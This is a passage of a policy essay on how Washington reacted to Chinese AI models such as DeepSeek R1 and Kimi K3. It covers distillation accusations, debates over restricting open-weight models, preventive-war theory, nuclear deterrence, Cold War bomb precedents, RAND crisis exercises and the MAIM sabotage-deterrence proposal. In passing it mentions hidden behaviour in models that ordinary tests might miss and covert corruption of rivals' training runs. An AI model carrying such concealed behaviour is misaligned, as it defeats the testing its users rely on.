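The evidence from Zhipu and MiniMax is weaker than it seems. Neither company was listed in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt their shares as badly as K3 did. Meta is a better comparison because it was listed both times and develops its own models. Its shares rose after R1 and fell after K3, as we would expect if the argument is right.

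The matching falls in the S&P 500 are probably a coincidence. The K3 window covers two trading days and the R1 window only one, and a 1.5 per cent fall over two days is not unusual. Taboga is as cautious about the K3 figures as about those for R1, because in July 2026 companies were reporting earnings, as in January 2025, investors were revising their view of chip companies in general, and fighting between the United States and Iran had escalated again. The war could easily explain most of the fall in a broad index, but hardly why Zhipu lost a third of its value in two days.

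Within days, Moonshot ran short of computing power, as DeepSeek had in February 2025, and stopped accepting new subscribers. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5 within days, and it went to the top of the Artificial Analysis index.

### Washington's reaction to K3

The Trump administration was much more hostile to K3 than it had been to R1, which the president had called a positive development. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable through large-scale, covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that in cases of theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) notes that the administration was also careful to defend open-weight models and ordinary distillation. The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong* reports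 that the Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips.

Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using Fable's answers. Taboga gives a reason to doubt that copying alone could have produced K3. Suppose that a copy departs from what the original model would do with probability ε at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is:

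1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the copy departs from the original once in every 100 steps on average, it has a 63 per cent chance of going off course during a 100-step task. It is then in a situation that the original's answers never covered, and it may be unable to recover. Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in recovering from its own mistakes. K3 was second only to Fable 5 on a test of long office projects, which suggests that Moonshot did a good deal of reinforcement learning itself. Moonshot could still have used Claude's answers to give that training a better start. The requests that Anthropic had attributed to Moonshot in February were about coding, tool use and long tasks, which are also K3's strengths.

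China's commerce ministry replied that there was no evidence for the charge. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson argued that Chinese models now appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This argument is weak because a developer can collect a model's answers and train on them within weeks. The spokesperson also promised to defend Chinese interests against sanctions but asked for more dialogue on AI.

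Some officials wanted to go further than sanctions and drive Chinese models out of the American market. They had tried before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered several such measures in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI developers on the Entity List
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using their models
- making American companies that host the models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach
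- using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains against them

Colleagues who wanted light regulation stopped all of these. As a result, the administration seemed calmer about Chinese models in 2025 than some of its officials were. By July 2026 some of the opponents had left, and K3 gave the supporters a new argument. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed developers of asking the government to eliminate their competitors. PBS's *Breakthroughs in Chinese AI models threaten U.S. lead in tech race* reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had raised the alarm but said they only wanted fair competition.

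### The argument over restricting Chinese models

Other companies organised against a ban. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter, which Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces with a longer list of signatories. They argued that open-weight models let businesses and universities use advanced AI cheaply and without depending on one supplier. They admitted that nobody can recall a released model and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as good as the attackers' and that many independent researchers will find flaws that a single developer would miss. They asked the government to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

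Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that the signatories did not mention China and that none of the first 25 sold access to a leading closed model. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). OpenAI and Google joined late, and Anthropic did not sign. Most signatories had something to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that open models run on, and DoorDash, a food delivery company, was already using Moonshot's models. The developers who wanted restrictions would also have benefited from getting them.

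Outside experts disagreed about what the government should examine. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* expresses concern about models that combine strong coding ability, low cost, open weights and missing safeguards, and favours measures aimed at Chinese models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model, American or Chinese, for its ability to help with hacking or biological weapons and for the risk of losing control of it, and allowing only those that pass into the American market.

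The case for testing is good because general ability turned out to be a poor guide to danger. British and American government testers reported on 23 July that K3 was well below the leading models at hacking. In September, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A rule based on overall scores might have banned K3 and missed Zhipu's model. Neither testing nor a ban would stop foreign criminals from downloading a dangerous model.

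That November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, made the fullest case for acting against Chinese models. The two chairmen compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers had bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argued that AI models would be even harder to remove, since a company can download one, modify it and build it into other products under a new name. They also wrote that Chinese developers were operating at a loss with state support, and that Beijing had reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

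The comparison is only partly convincing. A phone network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, but a company that has downloaded K3 can keep running it on American servers whatever Moonshot or Beijing decides, though it could still become dependent on the next version. The chairmen's concern about hidden behaviour is harder to dismiss, because ordinary tests might not reveal such behaviour and moving the model to an American server would not remove it.

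### How the reaction changed

Chip investors worried much less about K3 than they had about R1, having seen Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than double in between. Washington's reaction hardened even though K3 was the smaller surprise. Officials probably cared more about how many Americans now used Chinese models than about the size of the surprise. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October 2026 were all Chinese. Even a federal website had used a model from Alibaba.

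In January 2025, people in Washington mostly asked how DeepSeek had done so well and whether chip controls had failed. After K3, the debate shifted to whether Moonshot had stolen the model's abilities and whether American companies should be free to use it.

The US government's actions were milder than its language. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Security agencies had issued their September advisory, and Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Anthropic did more than the government to obstruct copying directly, by limiting how users could edit past conversations to extract Claude's reasoning.

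The strongest measure after K3 was the November rule on rented chips, which bears directly on how Moonshot reportedly trained the model. The rule's stated aim is to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). But the Megaspeed scandal is a more obvious reason for its timing than K3. Bessent had just criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said in an unusual statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule.

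Trade relations also restrained the administration. On the day it announced the rule, Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. He suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, and said, "We're having a very good relationship with China right now," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). That week officials were discussing a plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne describes the plan as a way to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

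## Why the response stopped short of force

In the nearly two years after R1 came out, the United States changed its chip rules several times, kept a Chinese app off government devices and accused Chinese companies of copying American models. There is no public record of an American official proposing an attack on DeepSeek or any other Chinese AI developer. This needs explaining because countries have gone to war over a rival's growing strength, and many people expect AI to make the leading country much stronger.

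### How a rival's rise can lead to war

War between rational governments is a puzzle, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. If both sides could foresee how a war would end, they would do better to agree on something like that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave two main reasons they might fail to agree. A government may have information about its own strength or resolve that it cannot credibly share. Or both governments may prefer a deal to war but have no way to make each other keep it.

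A rival's rise makes deals hard to keep. A country that expects to grow stronger wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it would promise to demand little later. Nobody can enforce that promise, and once the country is strong it will be tempted to ask for more. Its rival can see this coming and may decide to fight while it still has the advantage. According to Fearon, the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

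Fearon's main example is 1914. German leaders watched Russia's army grow and worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a Balkan policy that could break up their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

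Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for when attacking pays. Suppose that two countries divide something worth 1 in every period. The rising country would win a war now with probability p, and a war in any later period with probability p + Δ. A war settles the dispute for good but destroys a fraction d of the value. If both countries care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining country can expect:

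from fighting now: (1 − p)(1 − d)

from waiting: at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

The amount subtracted in the second line is what the declining country must later concede to keep its stronger rival from fighting. Attacking is better than waiting when:

Δ(1 − d) > d, or equivalently Δ > d ÷ (1 − d)

The shift in power must therefore be somewhat larger than the share of the value that war would destroy. Fearon's version of the condition is δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances before and after the shift, c is the declining country's cost of war and δ measures how much it values the future. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches 0, so a very patient country would fight over almost any shift, because the cost of war occurs only once and is tiny compared with an endless stream of benefits. Powell criticised a related model of Fearon's for the same reason.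 In Powell's version, war destroys a share of all future benefits, which seems more realistic for a war between large powers.

Suppose China would now have a 40 per cent chance of winning a war with the United States. R1 can hardly have changed the military balance, but assume generously that it raised that chance by one percentage point. The table compares this with a 40-point shift, like the one some people imagine AGI might cause. The last two columns give the share of the disputed value that the United States could expect to keep.

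| Case | China's chance of winning | Share war destroys | Fight now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | 40% → 41% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Large shift | 40% → 80% | 10% | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Large shift, very destructive war | 40% → 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If war destroys a tenth of the value, attacking is worthwhile only when the shift is larger than about 11 points. The assumed effect of R1 is far smaller. If war destroys half the value, the threshold is 100 points, which no shift can exceed.

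Real leaders would also be unsure whether the shift would happen. If they gave a 40-point shift only a one-in-five chance, it would count in this calculation as an 8-point shift, which is below the threshold even for the less destructive war. The model assumes that war ends the dispute, but a raid that only set a rival back a year would prevent much less of the shift.

The LessWrong forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and finds a significant risk of war before one country gets it. R1 is not evidence against this argument, which is about shifts like the one in the second row.

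### How R1 scores on the conditions for an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied this kind of theory to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The table applies their four variables to R1, as quoted by Jack Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430* from another version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The scores are rough judgements.

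| Variable | What would encourage an attack | R1 in early 2025 | Pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | A large, fast and lasting shift | About four months behind o1, with its methods published | Very weak |
| Effectiveness of an attack | A few targets the rival cannot replace | Copies of the weights around the world and several capable Chinese developers | Very weak |
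| Cost of an attack | A rival that cannot hit back | A nuclear power and major trading partner | Very weak for open attack, stronger for covert action |
| Belief that conflict is inevitable | Leaders who expect to fight anyway | Rivalry over Taiwan, but a president who wanted trade deals | Moderate |

The political scientist Jack Levy had published a similar list of variables in 1987, which also included leaders' willingness to take risks and the military's political influence. Neither seems to have mattered much after R1, since businesspeople, members of Congress and trade officials did most of the arguing.

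One serious objection to the score for the shift in power is that leaders could have treated R1 as a warning of a much larger shift to come, even though the model itself changed little. If a small company could match o1 with 2,048 weakened chips, perhaps China would soon lead. But the United States still had better models and far more chips, so its leaders had time to wait for stronger evidence. They would lose little by waiting, because the next model would come out in a few months and anyone could test it.

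DeepSeek had also shared the source of its new strength. Fearon noted that a rising country can sometimes avoid attack by transferring or limiting whatever is making it stronger. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. DeepSeek presumably published R1 to win users and a reputation, but publication had a similar effect. American companies could run the model and copy the methods within days, so the release changed the balance between the two countries less than a secret model of the same quality would have.

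This kind of sharing is much harder to arrange for a decisive technology. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could credibly promise its rivals not to abuse a decisive advantage gained from AI. The paper concludes that this would be difficult if those rivals were confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and abuse it. If they were unsure, even imperfect assurances might keep them from attacking.

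Publishing R1 also left very little to attack. By 27 January, when the alarm began, people had been downloading the model for a week and researchers in Hong Kong had imitated its training on a small scale. Destroying every computer DeepSeek owned would not have eliminated it. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many protected data centres, so that no single strike can stop it. An open-weight release gives a finished model similar protection at almost no cost, because copies end up on many people's computers.

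This explanation fits R1 better than it fits DeepSeek, which still had engineers, chips and unpublished plans. An attack on them could have delayed its next model. The Chinese government evidently thought the engineers worth protecting, since some had to hand in their passports. But Moonshot had released a comparable reasoning model on the same day, and Chinese companies also used data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. To slow Chinese AI as a whole, an attacker would have needed to hit many places, some in friendly countries. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

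R1 fits neither of the motives Burdette and Demelash compare, because nobody had AGI to monopolise. The closest thing to a monopoly was OpenAI's brief lead in reasoning models, which ended before most Americans knew it was in danger. A government can only prevent an advance it sees coming, and once a rival's surprise success is public, force can at most delay later advances.

### Uncertainty about what a rival has

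Fearon's other explanation for war, private information, matters more when the surprise is a secret. His example is Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win a war, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about how its reformed army would fight. It could not prove this to the Russians without giving away its plans, and they would not have believed an announcement alone. Russia therefore refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

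In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments know it may be coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but much of what matters in AI is code and data on private computers. When they cannot see what a rival has, they tend to assume the worst. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore thinks fast progress could be safer than slow progress if rivals can follow it through published tests, information about computing power and disclosures about new models.

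R1 gives her argument some support. People could test the model for themselves, and they soon found it was roughly as good as o1 and no better. A rumour that a secret Chinese laboratory had matched or passed OpenAI would have been much harder to assess, and officials might have imagined something far more powerful.

But disclosure settled only part of the uncertainty. Outsiders still disagreed about whether DeepSeek had 10,000 chips or 60,000, and whether any were banned H100s. Its chip supply was a better guide to China's future strength than R1's test scores, yet the response stayed economic. The timing is also a problem for Kreps's argument. The panic began a week after DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a detailed account of its methods, so openness calmed people only after they had noticed the model and had time to study it.

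Powell points out that better information sometimes makes war more likely, because a government may learn that it would rather fight its rival than accommodate it. In 1938 British officials were unsure how far Hitler meant to go. By late August 1939 they were much surer, and the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". The facts about R1 were reassuring, so learning them had a calming effect. If DeepSeek had published proof that it was two years ahead of every American company, the same openness could have caused a crisis.

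### What leaders believed about AI

In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that the actual speed of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what leaders believe about it. A government could therefore attack over an imagined threat or ignore a real one. AI competition would cause a war only if it gave leaders a motive to use force and they then decided that force was worth its risks.

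American leaders in early 2025 showed little sign of thinking that R1 had brought China close to a decisive weapon. In his first remarks, Trump treated it mainly as a business matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such attitudes may be common because policymakers without concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. The paper considers this complacency dangerous because it could lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control of AI, but it may also make preventive war less likely.

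*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), published the same month as R1, lists conditions under which a country could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war between great powers. Its rivals would have to be unaware of the stakes, unable to see the project, or confident that they could still win. When R1 came out, Americans could see what DeepSeek had done, but many of their leaders were probably not thinking about superintelligence, and most of the others believed the United States could still win.

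Disbelief cannot be the whole explanation, because some people took AGI very seriously and still did not ask for force. Dario Amodei thought extremely powerful AI was probably only a few years away and might give one side a lasting advantage. These are close to the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash consider most dangerous, yet Amodei asked for better-enforced chip controls. The House committee that called DeepSeek a profound threat wanted tighter controls and closer monitoring of Chinese work on AGI. Neither a company director nor a congressional committee has to decide whether to order an attack, though. In RAND's crisis exercises, described in Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025), players who believed in a first-mover advantage did favour a more aggressive response.

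Clark noticed that this leaves people who advise governments with an uncomfortable choice. If they convince leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful, the leaders may prepare for it better, but they may also become more willing to attack a rival that seems about to build it. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he admits that companies looking for investment have a strong incentive to oversell it.

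### Nuclear weapons

An open attack on Chinese data centres would have meant attacking a country with hundreds of nuclear warheads. In a 2025 chapter in the RAND collection, Fearon argues that even AGI would not remove this obstacle. A country would need either to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or to build an almost perfect defence against them. Destroying the weapons would require thousands of steps to go right, against hidden submarines, mobile launchers and decoys, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. A defence would have to stop every means of delivery, including bombs the rival had already smuggled in and hidden.

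He illustrates the point with North Korea. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion because even a much richer and better-armed rival cannot conquer it without unacceptable losses.

Nuclear weapons therefore affect both sides of Powell's condition. They increase d, the share of the value that a war would destroy. They also reduce Δ, because a rival with better AI would still find it very hard to conquer a nuclear power or force it to give up something vital. Fearon concludes that fear of a rival reaching AGI first does not justify panic or extreme measures now.

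His argument is persuasive about invasion, but it leaves several ways for a conflict to begin. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the outcome depends heavily on how much each side cares. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that a government might accept that risk, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if it clearly saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Goldstein and Salib have also asked whether AGI will end nuclear deterrence. Even if Fearon is right about the engineering, leaders could act on a mistaken belief that their deterrent was about to fail.

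Nuclear deterrence probably had little effect in the case of R1, because nobody in the public record seems to have been tempted to attack. Deterrence also applies only to attacks large enough to risk a nuclear reply. Mueller thinks there must be some level below which limited or ambiguous attacks carry almost no such risk, though nobody can say in advance where it is. Fear of nuclear war is therefore a stronger reason to avoid bombing a data centre than to avoid sabotaging its software.

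### Cheaper ways to slow a rival

The United States had begun to slow Chinese AI before DeepSeek surprised it. The chip controls of October 2022, much like a preventive attack, were meant to keep China from becoming stronger later. When R1 came out, officials had a policy in place, a legal process for changing it and several obvious gaps to close. Within days two members of Congress asked for limits on the H20 chip, and within three months the government had imposed them.

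Force would have cost much more than these measures, so it would have had to work enough better to justify the difference. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a country may fight if it expects eliminating a threat to cost less than staying armed against it year after year. After R1, the United States could stay ahead at little cost to the government because private companies were already paying for the data centres. DeepSeek's published methods also made each chip more useful to those companies.

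A country that is behind also has a peaceful alternative. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies build AGI first and then put it to use faster than they do. In that case, attacking those companies would destroy the research China hoped to learn from. A developer that copies American models through distillation, as DeepSeek was accused of doing, also benefits when those models improve.

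This explanation fits the documents best of those concerned with means. The documents show officials choosing among licences, blacklists, advisories and disclosure rules, and often holding back even from those to protect a trade deal. The government hesitated to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, so it was very far from using military force against the company.

The United States responded to R1 with economic measures, but such measures can be coercive and can lead to war. In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and cut off most of Japan's oil. Japan's leaders, facing a steady loss of strength, attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a desperate government that started a disastrous war, and says Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Chip controls are much less severe than an oil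 embargo, because China can make some chips, rent others and keep its economy running. But as AI grows more important, a chip embargo could become more like an oil embargo, and more dangerous.

### Actions that outsiders might not see

Nobody outside government can rule out a covert attack. On 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's share price fell, DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Chinese state media reported that the attacking computers had American internet addresses. The Chinese security company QAX later said that botnets (networks of hijacked devices) had flooded DeepSeek with traffic.

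None of this shows that a government was responsible. An internet address shows where a machine is, not where the person controlling it is, and criminals rent out botnets to anyone who pays. A company that had just become world-famous was also an obvious target for extortionists and pranksters, and some of the disruption may have come from the rush of new users overloading the service. Slowing a chatbot for a few days would also have done little to hold back Chinese AI. A government with that aim would have found it more useful to steal DeepSeek's plans or quietly corrupt its training runs, and outsiders would have been less likely to notice.

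The lack of evidence for such operations is only mildly reassuring. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, in 2010 and later traced an early version back to at least 2007. Less time than that has passed since R1's release. Suppose someone initially put the chance that a government had sabotaged DeepSeek at 5 per cent, and thought such an operation would have had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate only to about 3.6 per cent.

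Mueller adds that an attacker who expects to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation, although attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. The public record therefore shows only that the United States did not openly use force and that there is no good evidence it did so secretly.

### How much one peaceful outcome proves

Several of these explanations would each have been enough on its own to prevent an open attack. The small size of the shift probably mattered most, because it left leaders with no motive to attack, and obstacles matter only to leaders who have one. But the episode does not show whether fear of nuclear war, or the availability of export controls, would have prevented an attack if leaders had been badly frightened.

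It is also weak evidence about whether governments would stay peaceful after a larger surprise. Under a restraint theory, governments almost always answer a rival's AI progress with economic and technological measures, however large that progress is. Under an escalation theory, they do so after small surprises but often use force after large ones. Suppose someone thinks the two theories equally likely and gives the following chances of a peaceful response, which are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

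| | Restraint theory | Escalation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Peace after a surprise like R1 | 99.9% | 99% |
| Peace after a very large surprise | 95% | 50% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the restraint theory after the peaceful response to R1 is:

(0.5 × 0.999) ÷ (0.5 × 0.999 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.502

Peace after R1 was very likely under both theories, so observing it gives almost no reason to prefer one of them. The probability of the theory under which force is less likely after a very large surprise has risen from 50 per cent to 50.2 per cent, and the estimated chance of force after such a surprise has fallen from 27.5 per cent to 27.4 per cent.

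A peaceful response to a very large surprise would raise the probability of the restraint theory from 50 per cent to about 66 per cent. On these numbers, about 71 episodes like R1 would provide as much evidence. The response to Kimi K3 in 2026 counts as one more such episode at most, since K3 was a smaller surprise and the response involved many of the same officials and export controls.

Someone who had expected R1 to bring a serious risk of war should learn more from the outcome. If the escalation theory had implied a 20 per cent chance of force after R1, the restraint theory would now have a probability of about 56 per cent. But it is hard to find anyone who predicted such a risk, and Powell's condition gives no reason to predict one from so small a shift in power.

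## Whether a larger surprise would be met the same way

American leaders have faced much more alarming surprises than R1. Twice during the Cold War they had to decide what to do about a hostile country's first nuclear weapon.

### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris a few days later, and President Truman announced the news on 23 September. As late as 20 September, the CIA was circulating an estimate that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. That estimate was off by nearly four years, while people who believed in a two-year American lead before R1 were off by about 20 months. Copying played a part in 1949 too, since the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which spies had supplied.

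In January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy. His advisers finished the review, known as NSC-68, in April. They considered carrying on as before, withdrawing from commitments abroad, going to war, and building up American forces quickly. They expected the Soviet Union to have 200 bombs by mid-1954, enough to do the United States serious damage. This was close to the situation in which the theory of preventive war predicts an attack, since a large shift in power was coming and the Soviet Union could not yet do much damage to American cities.

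Truman's advisers rejected preventive war mainly because they did not think the United States could win it quickly. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of the country's industrial capacity and kill up to 2.7 million people without forcing it to surrender. NSC-68 also says that an atomic attack would not force a surrender, and adds that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It says, too, that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A week later Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

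After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the United States did not attack it but greatly expanded its own arsenal. American military spending more than tripled in the three years after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and in 1952 the United States tested the first thermonuclear device. A government could similarly avoid attacking a rival that was close to AGI and still start a very dangerous arms race.

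China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, surprised American officials less than the Soviet test of 1949, because they had expected it for years. They were wrong only about the date, as intelligence analysts had judged in August that China would probably not test before the end of the year. Yet officials studied an attack on China's nuclear sites in more practical detail than anything they had considered in 1949.

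In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, which ran from diplomacy to the use of a nuclear weapon. In July President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action. Khrushchev was not interested. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, compared an open American air raid with conventional bombs, a raid by the Chinese Nationalists in Taiwan, sabotage by agents already in China, and a parachute drop of Nationalist saboteurs. He advised against an attack for several reasons:

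- A small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much, since China would hardly dare to use it first against a far stronger United States.
- American intelligence might not have found all the important sites.
- Even a completely successful attack would delay the programme by only a few years.
- The United States would look like the aggressor, and China could retaliate elsewhere in Asia.

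On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a nuclear bomb than attack without provocation. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, or an attack if the United States and China were already fighting over something else. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador made clear that his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

The Soviet bomb test of 1949 is better evidence than R1 about how the United States would respond to a large surprise. Under the invented numbers used earlier for the restraint and escalation theories, one peaceful response to a very large surprise lowers the estimated chance of force after the next one from 27.5 to about 21 per cent, a much bigger change than R1 could justify. This applies to a Chinese AGI only if it is similar enough to a Soviet bomb for the 1949 response to be relevant.

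The wider record is also less peaceful than these two cases. Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 both Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons or could do the attacker comparable damage. China today has both nuclear weapons and large conventional forces, which makes it much more like the Soviet Union of 1949. The chance that an attack would only delay a program seems to matter less, since Israel bombed Iraq's reactor even though Iraq could try again. Fear of retaliation was therefore probably the more important reason for American restraint in 1949, while in 1964 officials also doubted that the threat was serious enough to justify an attack.

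### RAND's crisis exercises

Two months after R1 came out, Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that the government should have plans ready for a technological surprise in which China gets ahead. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, listed a sudden "wonder weapon" among the dangers, such as an AI so good at finding software flaws that it could disable an enemy's computer defences in a single attack.

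RAND has been simulating such crises in exercises called "Day After AGI". Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, each about two hours long, and says they are meant to help people prepare for events rather than predict them. The players act as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security. According to RAND's report on another scenario, about a robot insurgency, someone playing the national security adviser leads the meeting. The players discuss what the crisis means, consider options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the president.

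The scenario closest to a larger version of R1 is "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times. In the first turn, players learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold it considered AGI and asked for direct government support.

According to Predd and colleagues, the players first had to decide whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company really had AGI, and neither was easy to judge. Players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. The United States took much the same kinds of measures in 2025.

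The players disagreed more about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American progress, while those who worried most about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, quickly enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures.

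That last result is the most worrying, because the usual procedures give people a chance to point out that the intelligence is poor. In 1964 officials had well over a year to think about China's nuclear programme, and the longer they studied an attack, the less attractive it looked. A president who believed that a rival would have AGI in 12 months, and that the winner would keep its advantage permanently, might not allow that much time for study.

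RAND uses "more aggressive" for a range of measures, not necessarily military, that might help American AI but damage relations with China in a crisis. The exercise does not show that belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggression, because RAND did not assign the belief to some players at random. People who were already hawkish may have been more inclined to hold it. A more informative version would brief half the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would not.

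Six runs are also very few. Even if no group in six had recommended force, the true rate among similar groups could be as high as 39 per cent, since a group with that tendency would still avoid force six times in a row about one time in 20:

(1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05

The players also chose from options that somebody else had written, and nobody would die if they chose badly. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, a game played only once or twice is useful mainly for showing how and why players reach their decisions. By that standard, the RAND exercises are quite informative about which beliefs people argue over in such a crisis, but nearly useless for estimating how often it would end in an attack.

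### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, published a proposal with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that treats attacks on AI projects as a likely and even useful part of the competition. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first. Hendrycks and Schmidt introduced it to a wider public that week in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. They opened with R1, calling it "a dangerous inflection point", and quoted Trump's remark about a wake-up call but left out that he had also called the release a positive development.

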